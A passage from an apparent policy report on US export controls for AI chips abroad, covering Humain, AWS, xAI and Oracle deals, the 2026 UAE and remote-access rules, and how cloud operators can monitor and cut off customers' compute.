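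It is also not public who buys the chips. Amazon calls the machines AWS infrastructure, which suggests that Amazon owns them. But an AWS executive described the partnership as combining Humain's "local expertise and investment" with Amazon's technology, and AWS sets the price of each AI Factory privately with the customer. Humain could be paying for the chips up front, paying a rent that covers their cost, or buying them outright. The arrangement matters for export law as well as accounting, because if Amazon brought in the chips under its own license and later sold them to Humain in Riyadh, the sale could count as an in-country transfer and need its own license.

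Humain will also sell the capacity, though AWS can sell it directly too. Humain agreed to join the AWS Solution Provider Program, through which companies resell AWS services to their own customers. A Saudi ministry might therefore sign a contract with Humain, log in to an AWS account, and run its model on machines that only AWS staff can touch. Humain would then probably know the customer better than Amazon does. G42's subsidiary Core42 is a similar intermediary between Microsoft and some of its customers in the UAE.

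The zone now looks smaller, at least at first. At a conference in Riyadh at the end of August 2026, Amazon said the two companies would make up to 50 megawatts available there by 2028. Spread over 150,000 accelerators, that is about 330 watts each. A single GB300 processor can draw around 1,400 watts, so 50 megawatts could power perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 of them. Trainium chips need less power, but are unlikely to need as little as 330 watts. Amazon did not say whether the 50 megawatts is a first installment or the plan has shrunk.

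Amazon also has a more conventional project in Saudi Arabia, a $5.3 billion AWS region separate from the AI Zone. In August it expected to open the region in December 2026. Amazon will run its own cloud there for anyone who signs up, as AWS usually does, and customers will include the telecommunications company stc. Amazon has not said how many export-controlled chips the region will have, if any. The region might also become the parent region of the AI Zone, but that is a guess.

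### xAI and Humain's other partners

Elon Musk's AI company xAI signed a framework agreement with Humain in November 2025. HUMAIN (2025) described the agreement's aim as "designing, building, and operating" new data centers in Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that the main site would have 500 megawatts of capacity and use Nvidia chips. Musk put the first phase at 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

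xAI is on Lutnick's list of approved operators, but its business is rather different from that of AWS or Microsoft. It makes the Grok models and needs computing power mostly for itself. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes the site as xAI's first major computing deployment outside the United States, and reports that Humain will deploy Grok across the country. With xAI as both operator and main user, there would be fewer outside customers to check. There would also be less of a separation between the company that polices the site and the company that wants to use it. All this assumes that xAI will be the operator, which the public descriptions of the agreement don't settle. They don't settle who buys the chips either.

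In other Humain deals the American company is clearly something else:

- AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, and Cisco are minority shareholders in a joint venture with Humain. According to EnterpriseAM, they will supply its chips and network equipment and share its gains and losses. The venture plans a 100-megawatt data center for Luma AI, a video startup, and a total of 1 gigawatt by 2030.
- Humain runs its own cloud on Nvidia chips for Saudi customers in government, finance, energy and other sectors, as Middle East AI News reported. Here the sovereign owner is also the operator.
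- In October 2026 Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Neither company named the customer.

The 50 megawatts for the unnamed customer matches both the capacity that AWS announced in August and the first phase of xAI's site, so the customer could be either company, or another one. If Humain owns these chips and an American company rents them, the state-backed company is the supplier and the American company is the customer, which reverses their usual roles. Such a project could still be US-operated if the American company ran the control plane, but not if it only logged in to Humain's cloud.

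### Oracle's partner-run clouds

Oracle sells its cloud abroad in two forms. With a Dedicated Region, Oracle installs its cloud in the customer's building and runs it, much as AWS does with an AI Factory. With Oracle Alloy, introduced in 2022, a local firm runs Oracle's software, sells the service under its own name, sets its own prices and deals with the customers. Fujitsu and Nomura Research Institute have adopted Alloy in Japan, as has the telecom company du in the UAE.

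An Alloy cloud is not US-operated in any useful sense, because the local firm creates the accounts and decides whom to serve. It may have the same software as a cloud that Oracle runs and seem almost identical to a user. Oracle still writes and updates the software, which gives it some influence. If an Alloy site had export-controlled AI chips, BIS would mainly be relying on the local firm to keep out the wrong customers. Alloy doesn't require such chips, and plenty of government and business software runs without them.

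A phrase like "Oracle's cloud in the UAE" could therefore mean Oracle's own region, its part in Stargate UAE, or du's service.

### A Norwegian comparison

When export rules don't push American companies to own the chips, they may rent them instead, as Microsoft agreed to do in Norway. In September 2025 it agreed to pay about $6.2 billion over five years for AI computing power in Narvik, in the north of the country. A joint venture between Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, would provide the data center and the Nvidia chips in it.

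Norway was outside the country groups for which BIS required a license, so the US government had no need to ask for an American operator. Microsoft chose to rent from a foreign owner because it needed capacity and the power in Narvik was cheap and renewable. In the Gulf, where a license is required, an American company with a good record can offer a better chance of getting the chips at all.

### The deals side by side

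In the table, "not public" means that the companies have not said, and "probably" marks an inference.

| Deal | License holder | Chip owner | Building owner | Operator | Main customers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Not public | Not public; perhaps Oracle, G42 or both | Probably G42, which pays for construction | OpenAI and Oracle | UAE government and businesses; probably OpenAI itself | Due in 2026; no confirmed start |
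| AWS and Humain, AI Zone in Riyadh | Not public | Not public | Humain | AWS | Saudi and international organizations | Up to 50 MW by 2028 |
| AWS region in Saudi Arabia | Not public | Probably AWS | Not public | AWS | Saudi companies and public bodies | Due in December 2026 |
| xAI and Humain, 500 MW site | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public; perhaps xAI | Probably xAI | Framework agreement from November 2025; first phase of 50 MW |
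| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Not public | Probably the joint venture | Probably the joint venture | Not public | Luma AI | First 100 MW planned; construction due to start in 2026 |
| Humain's 50 MW for a US customer | Not public | Probably Humain | Not public | Not public | One unnamed US company | Announced in October 2026 |
| Microsoft in Narvik, Norway | None needed in 2025 | Nscale and Aker's joint venture | Probably the joint venture | Division of work not public | Microsoft | Agreed in September 2025, with delivery in stages from 2026 |

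## What do US export rules now require of American operators abroad?

Until November 2026, US export law dealt with shipping AI chips and barely covered renting them out. A US operator's duties toward its customers came mostly from the secret conditions in its own licenses. Two BIS rules changed this. The first, from July 2026, lets eight American companies and a few Emirati recipients bring chips into the UAE without a license. The second, which took effect on November 19, requires a license when a data center abroad rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if an American company runs the data center.

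### Why renting out a chip did not count as an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that the EAR do not cover selling computing power over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporting meant sending hardware or software out of the country, or letting someone abroad download software, so a customer in Shanghai could log in to a server in Virginia without an export taking place. BIS took the same view of letting foreign users run programs on an American server, provided that they could not download the programs and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

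The opinion came years before the AI boom, and it left a large gap. A Chinese company that could not buy a single H100 could rent thousands of them in another country, and in general neither the company nor the data center broke US export law. (Separate limits on helping weapons programs and military intelligence still applied.)

BIS could therefore restrict customers only indirectly, by writing limits into the license when an operator needed one to receive the chips. It reportedly did this with Microsoft's 2024 license for the UAE. Microsoft's suppliers needed no license for Norway, so BIS could not set customer limits there in this way. An operator might have to refuse a customer in Abu Dhabi that it could accept in Narvik.

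### Chinese companies outside China

BIS has always treated selling chips to Chinese companies more strictly than renting to them. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a license to send advanced computing items anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country (a "D:5 company"). By 2026, some exporters doubted that this requirement was still in force, because BIS had moved much of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025. BIS never enforced that scheme, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

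BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the license requirement still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that the requirement extends to subsidiaries operating outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

In the guidance, BIS wrote that "until further notice", data centers run by "bona fide operators" who otherwise complied with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not receive a server with controlled chips without a license, but could still rent one in a data center there.

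### The UAE rule of July 2026

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10. It moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missiles, to Group A:5, which otherwise consists mostly of close US allies.

Advanced computing items still need a license "to or within" the UAE, unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the list of approved recipients in Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. BIS was enforcing its country-based license requirement only for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the UAE's change of groups alone would have more or less let anyone there buy AI chips freely. BIS kept the UAE under the requirement by adding it by name.

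The list has three groups:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned companies, contractors and grantees do not qualify through their link to an agency.
- **G42 and Core42.** Their approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- **Eight companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their approval has no expiry date.

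The American companies and the government agencies can also use License Exception STA, a standing permission to ship many other sensitive goods to trusted recipients, but G42 and Core42 can get only the chips. BIS wants the American companies to be able to import equipment such as thermal imaging cameras to guard their data centers.

A US headquarters is not enough to qualify a company in the UAE. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, is not on the list and would need either a license or BIS's approval to join the list. Khazna, G42's data center developer, is not listed by name either, but that probably makes no difference when it is only a landlord, since a landlord neither receives nor uses the chips.

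The condition about "all end users" probably does not cover cloud customers, since someone who only rents a chip does not seem to meet BIS's definition of an end user. The exemption would also be nearly useless to companies like Oracle and Amazon if every customer needed approval.

The exemption does not depend on who buys the chips. Its condition for chips mentions only the consignee and end users. Supplement No. 8 does state explicitly that the purchaser need not be on the list, but only for shipments under License Exception STA. An Emirati investor could pay for servers and keep title to them while Oracle received and ran them, and the shipment might still need no license. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that is not on the list.

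The rule does not limit how many chips a listed recipient may import. It does not include the 500,000 chips a year and one-fifth share for G42 that the press reported in 2025, or the 35,000-chip ceiling in G42's November 2025 approval. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of processors.

Companies that want to join the list ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy may review ordinary license applications but have no formal role in this decision, even though approval is worth far more than a single license.

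#### What it would take for G42 to become American

BIS explains the April 2027 date by saying that G42 and Core42 must apply to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, but it does not define the phrase. G42 might qualify by incorporating in the United States, moving its headquarters there or acquiring an American parent. In its November rule, for a different exemption, BIS treats a company as American if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

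If G42 met such a test, it might remain much the same company, with Sheikh Tahnoon still in control, but more of its people, records and assets would be within reach of US courts.

If the approval expires, new shipments to G42 will need licenses again. Chips that arrived earlier will presumably stay where they are, since keeping a chip is not an export or a transfer. G42 therefore has a reason to take delivery of as many chips as it can before April 6.

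### What becomes of the old license conditions

Since July 10, Microsoft has not needed a license to bring chips into the UAE. License conditions lapse when the license is no longer required, so most or all of the conditions in Microsoft's 2024 and 2025 licenses, including the reported limits on customers, probably no longer bind it under export law. BIS did not address this in the rule.

Some limits survive:

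- Part 744 of the EAR, which restricts certain uses and users whatever the destination, still applies. BIS states this explicitly for everyone on the list.
- Microsoft cannot pass the servers on to an unlisted company in the UAE without a license, because the requirement covers transfers within the country.
- Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 is a private contract, so a change in export rules does not end it.
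- The companies may have made other promises to the US government that are not public.

Even so, the July rule oddly leaves the published law requiring less of Microsoft in Abu Dhabi than its licenses reportedly did. Washington had negotiated detailed security conditions with Microsoft, an operator it had reason to trust, and it removed the legal basis for those conditions less than a year after the last license. Supplement No. 8 contains no security standards for AI data centers and no duty to report on them. BIS may have secured equivalent commitments elsewhere, and it would be a little surprising if it had asked for nothing.

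For about four months, it also required very little of operators regarding their customers. The 2009 opinion still put cloud services outside the EAR, and the license conditions that had covered customers instead probably no longer applied.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap for every data center abroad. BIS published it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.

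BIS attached the new control to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Under section 744.24 of the EAR, a company needs a license to export or reexport advanced computing items, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data center that will give a D:5 company a significant volume of computing power. The access can be direct or indirect, and the data center can serve the D:5 company itself or do work on its behalf. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old carve-out for cloud services without entirely overturning it.

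For data centers outside the United States, this control depends on where the customers are headquartered, not where the data center is. A site in Abu Dhabi or Narvik falls under the rule if it serves a large enough Chinese customer. A data center in Virginia probably does not, because its chips never leave the United States. Some press reports got the scope wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the restrictions as covering data centers "in countries under U.S. arms embargoes".

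Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when someone deliberately avoids finding out. The rule therefore binds the chip maker as well as the operator. BIS also requires data centers and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership.

#### How much computing power is significant?

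The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, and a GB300 processor, one of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, has about 60,000.

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300 processors

Two hundred GB300 processors would fill just under three racks and draw 400 to 500 kilowatts with cooling. The first stage of Stargate UAE has room for 80,000 to 100,000 of them, so a Chinese customer could reach the threshold by using about a quarter of one percent of that capacity. Two hundred processors would be about 3 percent of Microsoft's licensed total in the UAE.

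The threshold limits training more strictly on newer chips than on older ones. The GB300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running finished models than for training them. A customer staying just under the limit could use about 200 GB300s or 760 H100s. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the GB300s perform about 500,000 trillion operations per second, a third less than the H100s' 750,000 trillion.

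A developer can still do quite a lot below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2024 model V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with the same computing speed. With 760 such chips, the same training would take about five months. Because TPP measures speed rather than total work, the threshold appears to limit how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can use them. The limit would be a serious obstacle to training the largest models of 2026, which need far more computing power than V3 did.

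It is less clear whose use counts toward the total. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate threshold for "companies" in the plural. The singular suggests a separate limit for each customer, which would let an operator serve ten unrelated Chinese customers with 150 GB300 processors each. The plural suggests a combined limit, which two such customers would exceed, so a cautious operator will add up the use of all of them.

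Another open question is what counts as access to computing power. BIS is worried about running advanced models as well as training them, so the rule seems to go further than the training ban in Microsoft's 2024 license. But a Chinese company that only sends questions to a finished model shares the hardware with thousands of other customers, so it is hard to say how many chips it is using at any moment.

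#### Linked data centers

Morrison Foerster reports that BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several such sites.

This could affect large American operators most. The big clouds are built to share work among the sites in a region. If the links between regions count too, a company might have to add up the AI chips that Chinese customers use in many countries, while a sovereign owner with one or two sites would have far fewer to count. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with many sites consider separating the machines that serve D:5 companies from the rest.

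#### Changes after the chips arrive

The EAR treat a change in the chips' end use within the same country as an in-country transfer, even if the chips do not move. For example, the end use would change if an operator in Norway filled its data center with European customers and two years later signed up a large Chinese developer. BIS states that the owner or operator of the data center, or whoever else makes the transfer, then needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export.

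The operator's duty therefore lasts as long as it has the chips. Until November, an operator outside the licensed countries had no comparable duty.

BIS also removed an exemption that foreign server makers might have used. A foreign-made product can ordinarily fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Under the new rule, an American chip in a foreign-made machine remains subject to the control, however small its share of the machine's value.

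#### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

Some data centers were already renting more than the threshold amount to D:5 companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, or "face future export restrictions". Johnson incorrectly wrote that this deadline applies to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Morrison Foerster mentions a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already in transit.

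An operator must have received its license by the deadline, and an ordinary application can take 90 days or more. An operator that applied on the first day could still have to suspend a customer while it waited.

BIS will decide applications to rent chips to D:5 companies case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. In a January 2026 rule, BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips going to D:5 companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company in Malaysia that wants to own 1,000 H100s should therefore expect a refusal, but a data center that wants to rent it the same chips has some chance of approval. BIS may think a renter is easier to cut off, or it may want room to approve harmless customers, such as a Chinese carmaker's European subsidiary.

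#### The exception for recommender systems

No license is needed for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exception presumably lets ByteDance keep renting chips to recommend TikTok videos.

Recommender systems run on the same kinds of chips as language models, and large companies use both. An operator that relies on the exception needs a way to tell whether a customer is using the chips to rank videos or to train a chatbot. The customer can promise in its contract not to train chatbots, but the operator may find that promise difficult to check without looking at what the customer is running.

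### Licenses for five more countries

The November rule also adds a license requirement for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS says countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences including import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

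The requirement does not apply to chips destined for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Unlike in the UAE, there is no list of approved companies, so CoreWeave qualifies as well as Microsoft.

The exemption carries a reporting duty, which Morrison Foerster says falls on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Nvidia or a server maker must therefore report if it ships the machines to Microsoft in Malaysia, while Microsoft must report if it exports them itself. BIS should at least learn which American companies are receiving chips in these countries, which is more than Supplement No. 8 provides for the UAE.

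In the UAE, the consignee and all end users must be on the list. The exemption for the five countries may be looser, which could matter a great deal to local landlords. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If "or" is accurate, a Malaysian company might be able to buy chips without a license for a data center that an American company runs. If both parties must be American, the American company has to receive the chips itself.

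The exemption gives an American cloud company a considerable advantage over local rivals. A Malaysian or Singaporean cloud company that wants the same chips has to apply, wait and perhaps accept conditions. Some of these companies may decide to resell an American service or lease out their buildings instead, as companies in the Gulf have done.

### Where headquarters count

Under both rules, whether a company needs a license to receive the chips depends partly on where it is headquartered. Under the November rule, it can also depend on where the company's customers are headquartered. The table applies the rules to an operator that is not itself a D:5 company.

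| Where the chips go | US-headquartered operator | Other operator |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | No license for the eight companies on the list and their subsidiaries; license for others | License, except for UAE agencies and, until April 6, 2027, G42 and Core42 |
| Saudi Arabia | License | License |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No license, but the exporter must report | License |
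| Norway | No license | No license |
| Any of these, if D:5 companies get more than 12,000,000 TPP | License, except for recommender systems | License, except for recommender systems |

Saudi Arabia is the main exception to American companies' advantage. It remains in Group D:4 and has no equivalent of Supplement No. 8, so Amazon needs a license for its chips in Riyadh just as Humain does, and license conditions matter as much there as they did before.

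Everywhere else in the table, a large US operator can now receive chips without an individual license, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to. The new control in the last row still applies because BIS placed it in part 744, which it said in July would continue to bind everyone in Supplement No. 8. Microsoft can import any number of GB300s into Abu Dhabi, but it needs a license to rent more than 200 of them to a Chinese AI developer.

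Unlike the conditions reported for Microsoft's 2024 license, the November rule is public and applies in every foreign country. But it is looser in some respects. The license's training ban reportedly had no threshold. The November rule also covers only companies, so it does not seem to stop a private individual in Shanghai from renting a few chips.

### How companies, politicians and governments have responded

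The rule is new, and most of the commentary so far has come from lawyers. Morrison Foerster told clients that some of the rule's revisions were unexpected and would have "major implications for a broad set of industries". The firm identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so both could change.

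Morrison Foerster's sharpest criticism is that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave D:5 companies remote access. Operators who rented chips to Chinese customers before November 2026 could point to the 2009 opinion, its 2014 reaffirmation and, since May, the guidance that bona fide operators could continue. If BIS now regards some of those arrangements as violations, these operators have good grounds to object.

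In its press release, BIS (2026) says that the National Security Council (the president's security staff) and the Treasury Department ordered the rule and wrote it. This is unusual because Treasury normally handles sanctions, not export controls. The arrangement may mean that BIS was less keen on the rule than other parts of the administration, but the press release does not explain it.

In Congress, the House China Select Committee had asked for limits on remote access in June 2025. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, called the rule "an important step" and said China had exploited the loophole for years, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, which is part of the committee's full name.)

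On November 17, two days before the rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Chips that Singapore's own companies could previously import without a license now require one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), also published on November 17, reported that Singapore's government was reviewing the rule.

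## What can the operator see, restrict and switch off?

To obey the November rule, an operator has to know how many chips a customer is using and who the customer really is. The operator knows the number of chips because it bills for them. The customer's true owner can be hard to find. The purpose of the work can also be hard to determine, because cloud companies generally do not look at their customers' programs and data.

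The idea of using cloud companies to oversee AI predates the rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that a company renting out computing power could protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what its customers do and enforce rules against them. The paper focused mainly on safety rules for the largest models, such as those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (since rescinded), but an operator needs much the same abilities to keep Chinese developers off its chips. The paper also considered control through the cloud more precise than export controls on chips, because an operator can limit or withdraw computing power after the customer has started using it.

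### Who holds each layer

A data center has several layers of control, and different companies can hold them. The company that holds a layer can observe certain things and may also be able to refuse a customer, slow the customer's work, revoke access or erase data. The table describes a typical site where a US operator runs its own cloud, perhaps in a leased building.

| Layer | Usual holder | What the holder can observe | How the holder can act |
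|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Landlord or operator | Total power use; who enters | Refuse entry; cut power to a whole hall |
| Servers | Operator | Power, heat and faults in each machine | Revoke a machine by switching it off; erase its drives |
| Staff at the racks | Operator, often with contractors | Cabling, serial numbers, missing parts | Revoke access by unplugging a machine; erase data by destroying drives |
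| Firmware and drivers | Chip maker writes them; operator or tenant installs them | How busy each chip is | Slow a chip by capping its power or speed |
| Software that assigns machines | Operator | Which customer has which machines, and for how long | Refuse more machines; slow a job by taking some back; revoke them all |
| Control plane | Operator, or a local partner | Accounts, logins, permissions | Refuse an account; revoke it |
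| Encryption keys | Operator or customer | Requests to use a key | Revoke a key to lock the data; erase the data by destroying the key |
| Workload | Customer | The program, the data and the model | Start, stop, copy or delete its own work |

A landlord who cuts the power stops every customer in the hall, including those who have done nothing wrong. The operator can be more selective, because most servers contain a small separate computer that lets the operator switch off that machine remotely, whatever software the tenant has installed.

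Suspending an account in the control plane stops the tenant from logging in or renting more machines, but a program already running may carry on. To stop it, the operator also has to take the machines back or switch them off.

An operator that is suspicious but not sure has the milder option of slowing a customer down. Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the computing power available to a questionable job while the operator investigates. Restricting the network between machines would especially slow a large training run, because its chips exchange results at every step, but would have little effect on a customer that uses each machine separately.

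The operator can erase encrypted data by destroying the only key, after which nobody can read it, even someone who steals the drives. But this doesn't affect copies the customer has already downloaded, and the operator may need the data as evidence.

The chip maker has some leverage of its own, because it supplies the updates and spare parts that keep the machines running.

The operator can see more of the workload when a customer only sends questions to a finished model. The operator usually runs the model itself in that case, so it can log requests and refuse individual ones, as far as its privacy terms allow.

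The operator also has to protect all these layers against intruders. Heim and colleagues thought that a careful provider and customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but that ordinary industry practice was "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers.

### What the operator learns without reading customer data

Operators already collect most of what they would need to check on their customers, mainly for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues based this on privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers. The main kinds of information are:

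- **Account identity.** The operator has names, billing addresses, payment details, and the internet addresses and devices from which people log in. A customer can fake much of this.
- **Chip-hours.** The operator knows which machines a customer has and for how long. The customer can hardly falsify this, because the operator assigns the machines.
- **Power and network traffic.** The operator can measure how much electricity a group of machines draws, how much data passes between them, and how much enters or leaves the site.
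- **The shape of the job.** Some operators record how busy each chip and its memory are. A training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside.

Chip-hours alone are enough to put a ceiling on what a customer could have trained. The operator multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the rental time and the share of the chips' capacity that the customer is likely to use. Heim and colleagues give the example of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. They estimate that it would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of capacity. (That seems high. At the H100's rated speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 38,000 would be enough.)

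They also recommend recording how fast a customer can compute, as well as how much computing it does in total, because a developer could split its training between two cloud companies so that neither recorded a total above the threshold. BIS's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is a measure of speed, so an operator can check a known customer against it with little more than the operator's own billing records.

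An operator cannot reliably infer what a model is for, what data went into it or how it works. Heim and colleagues found no way to verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data, which providers normally do only for maintenance or when the law compels them. An operator also cannot tell from technical measurements who owns the customer. For that, they point to the checks banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately control a company.

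### Recognizing a training run

When a large model is being trained, the chips all compute for a moment and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. Inference, which means answering users' questions, is less regular. Training also takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, because it involves calculating how to change the model's weights as well as producing an answer.

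In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy. They warned that real data centers were more varied than the test data, and that a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

The readings that Nvidia chips already produce would be the easiest for an operator to use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor and built a classifier to distinguish machine-learning training from other work. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate, detecting 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagging about 3 percent of the other work.

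These percentages are for half-minute stretches of activity. If the errors fell at random, a single chip running only inference would set off nearly 90 false alarms a day, so an operator would have to combine many readings before acting. The test runs were also small, lasting less than three minutes on average and using at most eight chips. Larger jobs may well be easier to spot, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did better on several chips than on one, but they did not test it on thousands.

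Someone who does not trust the chip's own readings can take measurements from its power cable instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a probe on a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. The traces covered 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Fitting such a probe to every chip in a large data center would take a lot of work.

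A meter on the building's power supply is far simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that such a meter, taking only two readings a second, could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But the power data was simulated, and other machinery with a regular cycle could set off the alarm.

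The simulated data center also devoted 90 percent of its AI power to one main job. A tenant with 5,000 chips in the first stage of Stargate UAE would have only 5 or 6 percent of the processors. Kimpson and colleagues did not test shares below 20 percent, so it is doubtful that a meter on the whole building would detect such a tenant. The operator can solve this problem by metering each group of racks, but an outsider, such as BIS or the landlord, might have only the building's total power use.

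A tenant that disguises its training can escape detection more often. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, the detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent. However, the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

Training is usually legal, which is the larger difficulty for export control. Signs of training matter if the customer promised to do something else, or if the operator already doubts the customer's identity. They do not show whose model is on the chips. They may not help much with BIS's exception for recommender systems either, because developers train those too. None of the three studies was designed to distinguish a recommender system from a chatbot.

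*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as the two converge technically. One common training method already mixes them by having the model generate many answers and then learn from the scores they receive.

### What reduces the operator's view

Some customers encrypt their stored data with keys that only they hold. The operator then cannot read the data or unlock it for anyone else. It can still count chip-hours, measure power and traffic, and switch the machines off.

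Confidential computing also protects a program while it is running. A secure area in the processor keeps the program and its data hidden from the operator's own software. Nvidia has offered this since the H100. It can make oversight harder, but it might also help by letting a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. For example, Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could prove it had not used a particular dataset. In 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

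The operator has even less technical information when a tenant rents whole machines. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the machine's underlying operating system, but a tenant that rents the whole machine often does, and could switch off or falsify the readings from the chips. The operator would then have to rely on measurements from outside the machine, such as power at the rack and traffic through its network switches. Large AI developers often rent whole machines, so the operator may have the worst data on the customers it most needs to monitor.

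The more important question is who the customer is, and a reseller such as Core42 or Humain can make this harder to answer. If the American operator knows only the reseller, it can measure the final customer's computing in detail without knowing that a Chinese company is paying for it.

In a partner-run cloud such as Oracle Alloy, the American company may see little beyond fault reports. Some systems can also work without a connection to their maker. Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that Azure Local can do this for some work over a period of time (*Oral evidence*, 2026). While it is disconnected, Microsoft presumably cannot observe it or switch it off remotely.

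Resellers and partner-run clouds are probably a bigger problem for export control than encryption is. Encryption mostly hides what operators have already promised not to look at, but a reseller can hide the customer's identity, which the November rule depends on.

### How cut-offs have worked in practice

Microsoft was at the center of three disputes in 2025 over cutting off customers' services. The disputes concerned email, storage and AI services, not large clusters of rented chips, but they give some idea of how quickly an operator acts and how its customers respond.

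#### The Israeli military unit

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review on August 15 and announced on September 25 that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). Microsoft did this without a government order, after concluding that there was evidence of mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service prohibit.

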